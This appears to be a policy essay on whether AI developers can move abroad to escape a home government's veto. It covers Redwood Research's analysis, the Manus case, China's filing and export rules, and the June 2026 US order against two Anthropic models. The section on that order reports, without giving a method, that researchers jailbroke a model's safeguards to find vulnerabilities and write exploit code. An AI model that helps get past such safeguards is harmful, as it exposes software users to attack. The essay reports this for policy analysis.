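| Staff | They travel and work from a new office | Visas, families, and travel bans if the home country imposes them |
| Legal seat | Shareholders exchange their shares for shares in a new foreign parent company | Shareholders' consent and tax law |
| Weights | Someone copies the file to a foreign server | Export controls, if they cover the file |
| New data centres | The company builds or rents abroad instead of at home | Export licences for chips, electricity supply and construction time |
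| Installed chips | The company ships them by the thousand | Export licences and months of lost work |
| Financing | The company finds foreign banks and investors | Loan terms and sanctions |
| Cloud contracts | The company rents computing power from someone else | A shortage of large providers outside the United States |

A model's weights are the easiest part of an AI company to move. A two-terabyte file takes less than five hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Installed chips, loans and cloud contracts are much harder to move because they depend on other companies and on officials who can withhold permission.

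Moving a company's legal seat achieves little by itself. If a Californian developer created a Dutch parent company, it would still train its models on the same American servers, within reach of American officials. American tax law would also still treat the company as American if its old shareholders owned at least 80% of the new parent.

### Why American developers probably cannot leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published in 2026 by the California AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines whether a leading American developer could move abroad against the government's wishes. It assumes that the company would move to escape American power. A company that still rented computers from an American cloud provider would remain subject to that power, since the government could give orders to the provider. The company would therefore have to move its chips, staff,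 money and intellectual property.

The government could use the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses, to stop the chips from leaving the country. Taking chips abroad counts as an export even if the company keeps them for its own use. The president can tighten these rules without asking Congress.

The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block the transactions a company would need to set up abroad, such as renting buildings, opening accounts and signing contracts. Once the president declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the law lets him freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Breaking either set of rules is a crime that can lead to prison.

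Redwood Research also argues that a leading AI developer could not move abroad in secret. Smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, while the developer would need to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan. Any American bank, cloud provider or shipping company that helped would be breaking the law too.

A desperate company might abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but Redwood Research expects it would fall behind its competitors. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. Chip manufacturers elsewhere depend on American equipment and software, so the government could press them to refuse the company's orders. It could also press banks, since almost every large international bank wants to keep doing business in the United States. This part of the argument is incomplete because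 Redwood Research found no good estimates of where each developer's computing power is.

Redwood Research compares a leading AI developer leaving the United States to Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. Officials in both parties treat AI leadership as a matter of national security, so the president would face strong pressure to act within days.

If this is right, American developers cannot credibly threaten to move abroad. Unless they had another way to avoid its rules, the government could demand safety work that costs almost as much as the model earns.

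### Objections

Readers of the essay had good reason to doubt whether moving the weights would be illegal, because the American control on closed weights never took practical effect. But the June order against two Anthropic models shows that officials can put particular models under export controls at short notice.

The emergency powers also have a gap, because Congress exempted "information or informational materials" from them. In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on this exemption when he stopped the government from banning the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights are information, but that would not help it move chips or open bank accounts.

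Most developers rent much of their computing power, so a company could move to Europe and keep using American data centres. But the American government could then order the operators of those data centres to cut it off. Such a move might therefore suit a company that dislikes American taxes or politics, but not one that wants to use a model the United States has refused.

The most serious objection is that a developer could move gradually. Suppose a developer has one unit of computing power, all in the United States, and doubles its total every year. If it installs every new chip abroad, it will have four units after two years, three of them abroad, without having moved any chips. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so the location of today's chips soon matters less than the location of the next ones.

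Redwood Research expects the government to also resist gradual moves, and notes that the company would still have to separate itself from American banks and cloud providers. A new rule in November 2026 partly supports this. It requires an American licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to The Standard's *Singapore in damage control after Nvidia scandal exposes China loophole*. But the list includes no European country, and a developer that expanded its European sites for ordinary commercial reasons might attract little attention until most of its capacity was there.

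Some readers pointed out that the American government lets Nvidia sell chips to China and lets American companies build data centres in the Middle East, so it might also let a developer leave the country. Redwood Research replies that Nvidia's profits and jobs remain in the United States when it sells chips abroad, and that the government can stop the sales later. The government would find it much harder to bring back a company that had left.

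The two sides disagree most about moves to allied countries. American researchers already join foreign companies such as the French developer Mistral, whose founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind, and the American government has not objected. Critics conclude that the government would impose sanctions on a company in France or Canada only in a very different political climate. Redwood Research answers that the United States has pressed its allies before, for example by threatening them over chip exports to China and using sanctions to stop European companies from trading with Iran. Those cases concerned dealings with a rival or an enemy. Using the same methods to keep an American company from moving to Canada would be new, so the precedents are only moderately strong.

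All these powers also depend on the president's willingness to use them. If Congress created a veto that the president disliked, he might not try very hard to keep a developer from escaping it. Redwood Research makes a convincing case that a company could not leave suddenly if the president were determined to stop it. Its argument applies less well to a slow shift of new investment abroad that no president tries to stop.

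### Threats to leave Europe and California

On 24 May 2023, during a tour of Europe, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised the draft EU AI Act. He told Time, as quoted by Quartz, that OpenAI would comply if it could and would otherwise "cease operating". Two days later he wrote that the company was excited to continue operating in Europe and had no plans to leave, according to DW (2023). Reuters' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe* (2023) describes this as reversing a threat.

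Altman had threatened to withdraw a product from the European market, which is much easier than moving a company. Even that threat lasted only two days, which suggests that the market was worth more to OpenAI than the rules would cost it. Altman also said he had heard that the draft would be softened, so he may have meant the threat mainly to pressure legislators.

In an August 2024 letter to California state senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) opposed his bill SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for the ability to cause catastrophic harm. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Fortune (2024) summarised this as a claim that companies would leave. Kwon did not say in that passage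 that OpenAI itself would leave.

The federal powers that Redwood Research describes would not apply to a company moving from San Francisco to Texas, because no export control stops a move between states. In his press release, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Wiener said that leaving California would not help companies avoid the bill, because it covered companies doing business in the state wherever they had their headquarters. He added that the technology industry had also predicted that companies would leave over California's data privacy law, and that this had not happened.

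Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody could test the prediction that it would drive AI companies out of California. The state later passed a lighter law, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco. That is weak evidence against the prediction, since the later law required less of them.

### Manus

The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect moved to another country, but the Chinese government still exercised authority over it. The company develops Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding. Manus runs on Western models rather than one the company trained itself, so the company had no weights to move.

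Reuters' *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* describes how Manus left China. In May 2025 the company raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. In July it closed its Chinese offices and dismissed dozens of employees. It then moved to Singapore without asking the Chinese authorities for approval, and its parent company incorporated there. Relocating let the company avoid American limits on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad. In December 2025 Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion.

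China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January 2026. In March regulators summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing, and later barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to undo the sale.

At first it was unclear how China could enforce its order blocking Meta's purchase of Manus. Manus was in Singapore, its staff had moved into Meta's offices there, and Meta said the sale had complied with the law. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that a completed deal is hard to unwind and that the order was mainly a warning and a bargaining tool before a meeting between the Chinese and American presidents, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of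 AI startup Manus*.

The order achieved more than that person expected. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had ended its operational and data-sharing links with Manus by June. On 11 August Manus said it was becoming independent again to comply with regulators "in specific parts of the world", and warned that some users might lose data (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). But Meta had already built the technology into some of its own products, and whatever its engineers learned in those months is much harder to return.

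China succeeded largely because the two founders were in Beijing and could not leave. Meta also had reasons to avoid a long dispute with China, where many of its advertisers are based. The order applied to the sale and did not require Manus to return to China. But even after Manus had moved its legal seat, staff and operations, China could block the sale that made the move profitable.

Carl Li, a partner at the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, wrote that regulators may now consider where the technology originated, where the main research took place and where the founders come from, as well as where the company is incorporated. By that standard, a company could remain subject to Chinese control for years after leaving.

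### Singapore after the Manus order

China then tightened its rules. Regulations on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July 2026 provide for supervision over the whole life of an investment and link it explicitly to national security. *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) reports that lawyers expected companies in sensitive sectors to seek more approvals and move more slowly, but that founders still wanted to go to Singapore. Advisers saw the rules as conditions that companies could meet in order to go abroad.

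By late 2026 founders were still leaving, but more discreetly. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* describes companies with a mix of Chinese and foreign founders, and people who arrive in Singapore with only an idea and start the company there. One firm that makes software that reads text in images is registered in Singapore, but contractors in Chengdu, China, do most of the engineering. Its managers believe American investors would value it at 10 to 15 times what it would be worth in China.

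A founder who leaves before building anything has no company, chips or contracts for the government to hold. China has tried to stop such departures by restricting the travel of AI researchers and executives, and reportedly of their relatives. Several founders in Singapore gave these reports as a reason for not returning, so the restrictions may keep some people in China while discouraging others from coming back.

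Moves in the other direction received less attention. Some well-known Chinese AI companies that wanted to sell shares at home moved their holding companies from places such as the Cayman Islands to the mainland, presumably to win official approval.

Singapore has grown as an AI centre mostly through new branches. More than 40 AI companies opened or announced offices there in 2026, according to a Bloomberg count in The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong*. Almost half were American, including Anthropic, about a fifth were European, and far fewer were Chinese. Anthropic's Singapore office is a base for selling in Asia, and its headquarters have not moved, so a count of new offices is weak evidence of companies escaping their home countries. It would also miss many founders who move quietly.

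### Austria's invitation to Anthropic

In June 2026, after the American order against Anthropic's models, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, suggested that the company move to Europe. He wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, offering "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that suits this company". The Austrian government released the letter, according to The Telegraph India's *Austria calls on European Union to host Anthropic amid US restrictions on*. Pröll did not explain how the move would work and accepted that people would doubt it was possible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*).

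The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls the proposal unrealistic because Anthropic sees itself as a patriotic American company and the Trump administration would probably retaliate. The article says Europe still has some leverage because American developers earn revenue there that helps pay for their data centres.

In *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, business consultant Dan Toma (2026) similarly argues that a company in Europe would still need American chips and cloud services, so Washington could stop it by cutting off either one. He puts the American share at about three-quarters of the world's frontier AI computing and about 70% of Europe's cloud market. He gives no source for either figure, but both fit Redwood Research's account of where the data centres are.

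Companies usually warn that strict rules will drive them out of Europe, but in his invitation Pröll presented European law as more predictable than American policy. A government that uses its powers suddenly can give a company a reason to leave, even if those powers also make leaving difficult.

### Relocation under environmental rules

*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews decades of research on whether factories move to escape environmental rules. In the studies it covers, countries that adopt strict rules first can lose a little trade and a few jobs and factories in the short run, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Other factors, including transport costs, closeness to customers, the quality of local workers and money already spent on existing sites, mattered much more to where companies operate.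 Strict rules also led companies to develop cleaner technology, but the gains did not generally cover the cost of the rules.

*Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2022) examined the emissions of 1,122 multinationals between 2007 and 2014, 261 of which were subject to the EU's carbon market. It found no sign that these companies had shifted emissions out of Europe, but concluded only that modest differences in carbon prices do not cause such a shift.

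Two other studies did find shifts in emissions. *Exporting pollution* (Itzhak Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) found that multinationals based in countries with strict environmental policies emitted more carbon in countries with weaker ones, although their worldwide emissions were lower. *Real effects of climate policy* (Söhnke Bartram, Kewei Hou and Sehoon Kim, 2022) found that, under California's carbon market, companies short of money moved emissions to plants they already owned in other states.

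None of these companies had to move its headquarters, because each could do more of its polluting work at a site it already had elsewhere. An AI developer with data centres in several countries could do the same with training, which would resemble the gradual move that Redwood Research's critics describe.

Environmental rules usually add a few per cent to a company's costs, while a refusal can take away all the income from a model, so developers would have a stronger reason to move than the companies in these studies. But no government in these studies was trying to keep the factories from leaving.

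### The claim that regulation drives AI abroad

Companies use the possibility of relocation as an argument against regulation in general. Abiri (2025) gives examples in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. OpenAI warned the American government in March 2025 that regulatory arbitrage would push AI development towards countries with little oversight. In April it told the British government that regulatory clarity, infrastructure costs and ease of compliance influence where companies train models. Tech Nation, a British organisation for start-ups, reported that 43% of the founders it surveyed were considering moving their headquarters abroad.

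Gilad Abiri, a law professor, argues that a country can adopt safety rules without losing its industry. He relies partly on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argues that Europe trails the United States in technology mainly because of its fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Bradford accepts that digital regulation imposes real costs, especially on smaller companies, but considers them much less important. Abiri also points out that China, which American companies most often name as the beneficiary of American rules, has binding rules of its own.

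His evidence that regulation can attract investment is less persuasive. He cites a British scheme that let financial companies test new products under supervision. It cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and companies that completed it raised 6.6 times as much investment as others. But companies that complete such a scheme are probably stronger to begin with. The scheme also sped up approval, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a power to refuse approval.

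The lobbying evidence has a similar weakness, because founders can tell a survey they are considering a move without acting on it. The British founders also complained about shortages of capital and skilled staff, so the 43% does not measure the effect of regulation. OpenAI's statement to the British government is more plausible, since it concerns the location of new training sites, which companies can change with each investment.

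The founders leaving China for Singapore are the clearest case of people moving because of government policy. They give American investment, low prices at home and limits on travel as their reasons, and Hindustan Times does not mention safety reviews among them.

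## China's registration rules for generative AI

China improvised its pursuit of Manus, which had already left the country, but its control over companies at home is more routine. Since August 2023, anyone who wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the public in mainland China has first needed the regulator's clearance. China therefore already has the kind of veto that American legislators are still drafting.

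### Which services need clearance

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* with six other government bodies in July 2023. The measures require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials apply this requirement to almost any chatbot that the public can use.

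The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, can simply mean notifying an authority. For generative AI, officials test the service before they issue a filing number, so the procedure works like a licence although the law does not call it one.

The Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model and use it internally, or sell access only abroad, without filing. If a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have network operators block it.

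### From application to filing number

The company that offers the service makes the application. If it only builds a product on another company's filed model, a simpler registration with the local authorities is usually enough. Otherwise the procedure has four main steps:

1. The provider tests its own service, or hires an outside assessor, and writes a security report.
2. It sends the provincial office of the CAC this report, its terms of service, its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
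3. Provincial officials check the documents and put their own questions to the model.
4. The national CAC reviews the case and, if it is satisfied, issues a filing number, which the provider must display to users.

The Measures set no deadline for the CAC to respond, so a provider gains nothing if the agency doesn't reply, unlike a developer under the proposed American AI Security Act.

A provider that launches a service without clearance risks an order to suspend it. Officials in Chongqing have made small companies close chatbots they had not filed with regulators. App stores also enforce the rules. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store about two weeks before the Measures took effect.

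### What the tests measure

The CAC's technical committee published detailed requirements in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over in November 2025 and kept much of the same structure. The 2024 document sets these minimums:

| Test | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 items, checked by hand | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
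| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

In the last test, the model must answer nearly all the questions, which cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. This stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

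The document lists 31 risks, more than half of them about political and social content. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", from inciting subversion to spreading pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

These pass marks suit harm from ordinary use. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. If it gave useful help with a biological weapon once in every 1,000 answers, it would score 99.9%. Showing that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below one in ten million, the objective in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, needs a different kind of evidence.

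The 2024 document tells providers to watch for dangerous capabilities, including deceiving people, self-copying, and helping with malicious software or biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of them. In September 2025 the committee published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses such weapons and the loss of human control at more length, but companies do not have to follow it. In early November 2026 China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

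### Delays and refusals

The first large companies received clearance at the end of August 2023. One was Baidu, which had presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March but limited it to invited users for more than five months. The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, more than 700 a year later and 1,245 by 31 October 2026. It therefore cleared about 50 a month in 2026, although many were specialised products, not new frontier models.

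The CAC lists the services it clears but not the ones it rejects, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time, and that the company had to talk to others in the industry to work out why. The model passed on the second attempt, and the whole process took months.

This account suggests that companies refused in China usually make changes and try again. A company that sells mainly to Chinese users earns little from them without a filing number, and adding filters costs much less than losing the market.

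A regulator can also use a veto for purposes unrelated to the content of the tests. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that an application by Apple and Alibaba to offer AI features on Chinese iPhones had stalled at the CAC because of the trade dispute with the United States. If the report is right, the delay was a bargaining tool. A regulator that has no deadline and gives no public reasons can delay an application this way without having to justify it.

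### Why the rules hold inside China

China has authority over the developer of a domestic service, its data centres, the app stores and the networks, whereas Italy could not act against DeepSeek's staff or servers. People can still use some foreign models through a VPN, but a Chinese company cannot build a mass-market business on customers who have to conceal their use of its product.

Users are also easy to identify. Webster writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that getting online and using the large platforms involves several layers of identity checks and surveillance. He thinks officials are probably right to believe they have the domestic internet under control. Anyone who used an unapproved model to organise protests would still have to reach people over monitored platforms, where the police could probably trace them.

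This argument also explains why open-weight models have not alarmed the authorities more. A person in China can download one and run it privately without filing. But Webster points out that the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, and that developers train them to observe some political limits. The Chinese system mainly controls mass communication, so a few private copies do little to undermine it. They would matter much more if the aim were to keep a dangerous ability from every criminal.

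### Why the same companies can publish abroad

The Interim Measures regulate services to the public in mainland China. A developer that posts model weights for foreigners to download is not providing such a service, so it does not need a filing number. A company in China that uses those weights to run a public chatbot has to file.

Despite the gap in the Measures, Webster is sure that the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. He concludes that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

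He gives several reasons why they might welcome such releases. Open models put Chinese technology into companies around the world, which may then buy Chinese cloud services. Open releases also help start-ups attract investors and staff. They let others supply the computing power, which matters because American export controls leave Chinese developers short of chips. Cheap open models also put pressure on the prices American companies can charge.

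Webster argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance AI development and security. Some observers took Xi Jinping's July 2026 call to encourage "open source and openness" as settled policy, but Webster notes that Xi's next point was about security and keeping AI under control. The Interim Measures likewise give equal weight to development and security. Webster considers it entirely possible that the hacking abilities of future models will lead Beijing to restrict open releases.

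### The talks of summer 2026

Days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that the government was considering such restrictions. The report, which The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, relies on three unnamed people familiar with the discussions. The Commerce Ministry had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai over the previous month. Two of the sources said the meetings covered limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open.

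One source said officials had also raised the idea of making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who may invest in AI start-ups. The scope was undecided, and any limits might apply only to future models. Neither the ministry nor the three companies responded to Reuters. The sources said officials were worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is good at finding software flaws, against China.

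Chinese legal experts had already discussed one possible design at a meeting in May, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to file basic open-source tools, while more advanced ones would go through a security review. The authorities would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keep them inside China. This would be much closer to a veto over dangerous abilities than the filing rules are.

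### The October proposal

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a milder proposal. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. China made a similar change in 2020, when it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

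Six of the AI entries are bans and 17 are restrictions, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The bans cover AI that exceeds set performance levels in writing and disguising malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover AI agents for those settings and models trained on "core data", the state's most protected category.

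The restrictions include tools that find software flaws, some agent technology and the core technology of the largest models. A model counts as one of the largest if it meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters (weights);
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, use or safety.

As of 20 October, no Chinese model was known to have passed the first test, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest Chinese model had used about a fifth of the required computation. Four recent models had passed the second test, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, but a developer could avoid it by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk finds the third test the vaguest, because ranking organisations often disagree and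 a top-ten place on a single measure might be enough to pass.

Whether a restricted model would need a licence also depends on how it goes abroad. The Commerce Ministry's test is whether the technology itself moves out of China, according to its explanation reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| Route abroad | What leaves China | Proposed treatment of a restricted model |
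|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for foreign customers | The model's answers | No licence |
| A lightweight version on a customer's device | A reduced model | No licence |
| The developer's own servers abroad | The weights, still under its control | Automatic licence available |
| Delivery of the weights to a foreign customer | The weights, under the customer's control | Ordinary licence |
| Publication of the weights | The weights, for anyone | Automatic licence available; no control once public |

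The ministry says a company with an automatic licence can in most cases export as soon as it has reported the export. It says it treats publication this way to support open-source development. A developer would face more scrutiny for sending the file to one customer than for publishing it, as under the abandoned American control on closed weights.

The proposal would therefore protect Chinese technology better than it would protect foreigners from dangerous models. Foreign customers could use a restricted model through its website, and hackers could download it if the developer published it. The bans are stricter because the automatic licence covers only restricted technologies, so a company could not use it to publish a banned tool for writing malicious code. Officials would still get notice of a release under an automatic licence, and the ministry could later end automatic licensing if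 it decided that open models had become too dangerous.

### What is already in force

In early December 2026 the catalogue change was still a proposal, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Public consultation had closed on 15 November.

A temporary registration requirement has applied since 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that a company must register with the Commerce Ministry before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it to a foreign user or lets a foreign owner take control of it. Companies must also register exports begun but not finished by 16 October. In ChinaTalk's reading, the rule on foreign control would cover a sale like that of Manus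 to Meta, even if the company had already moved its legal seat.

ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a duty, and thinks the ministry wants better information before deciding what to license. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registering is not the same as obtaining a licence, a difference that official statements have blurred. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the claim was unverified and that neither company had replied to questions.

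If registration brings "rights", companies may start to treat it as permission, much as filing became permission for domestic services. DeepSeek's case also suggests that the duty to register applies broadly. None of its models had two trillion parameters or was known to have used 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the company presumably registered because of a top-ten ranking or another entry on the list.

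### How developers have responded

Some companies became more cautious before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, although earlier Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world. Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

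The proposal may not be the only cause. Alibaba could earn more by keeping its best model to itself, and American developers had been limiting access to their most capable hacking models for months. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights in August, two months before the proposal appeared. In October the security company CrowdStrike also said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

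The proposal may push other developers to publish sooner. ChinaTalk points out that technology that is already public would fall outside the controls, so a company with a large model nearly ready has a reason to release the weights before the catalogue takes effect. Neither the filing rules nor the export licence could then restrict any abilities in those weights.

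## The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

The United States has no registration system like China's, so when its government decided in June 2026 that two AI models were too dangerous for foreigners to use, it relied on export law. Within hours of the order, the developer, Anthropic, switched off both models for all customers worldwide. The order is the fullest test so far of a home country's veto, although it came three days after the models' release.

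### Eighteen days of controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

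Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own employees. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down.

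A provider can usually tell which country a user is in, but that does not reveal the user's nationality. An Indian engineer may work in Seattle, for example. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

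### The jailbreak and the dispute over it

The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

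The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called it serious enough to make a cyber weapon work and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House hearing in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

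Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. When it later repeated the test on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. But a reporter said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the report also considered the order an overreaction.

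Anthropic also argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would halt nearly all new frontier models, because nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks. This argument is weaker, because a regulator might conclude that if no developer can meet a reasonable standard, none of them should release such models. The stronger complaint is that the government had not announced any standard, so neither Anthropic nor its competitors could know what would be enough.

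The lack of a standard also made it hard to rule out other motives. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after a disagreement over military use of its models, and the company was fighting that decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Like the reported delay of Apple's application in China, the order raised suspicion that a government was using control over a model to settle another dispute.

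### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

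- early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release;
- prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research and government testing;
- work with other developers on a shared, voluntary standard.

Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so it is hard to say how much the government gained from the order. In his letter withdrawing the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to impose them again if circumstances changed, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. The temporary ban had therefore given the government lasting influence over Anthropic's next releases, without passing a rule.

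### How the legal tool works

The government has not published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) and Rozenshtein, a law professor, both think it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the tool works in four steps:

1. BIS controls exports of goods, software and "technology", which includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item.
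2. It normally changes the list of controlled items by publishing a rule. To act at once, it can send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular export.
3. The company must stop that export until it has a licence. Anthropic's letter required one for any foreign person's access, according to S&P Global.
4. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Showing it to a French engineer in San Francisco is treated like sending it to France.

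BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The letters are private, and Kessler said they do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that ordinary licence decisions involve. The 2018 law also exempts BIS from the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies in court. A few officials can therefore stop a product in one evening, and the company has few legal grounds for objecting.

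The deemed-export rule also affects Anthropic's customers. If an American bank has built the model into its software, a foreign employee who uses that software may receive a controlled export without opening an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to trace such indirect uses, including automated agents that send requests to a model.

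### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Nobody had applied export controls to an AI model in this way before, and lawyers doubted that the law allowed it. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might have been controlling.

A control on the model's weights is the easiest to defend, because weights are plainly technology. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so this control would affect only foreign employees who can access them. It might even shut out researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

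The government could instead control dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, because these may be information needed to use a controlled item. That would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block such answers, which the two sides disputed.

The broadest possibility is that any foreign use of the model counts as an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests members did not think existing law clearly covered it.

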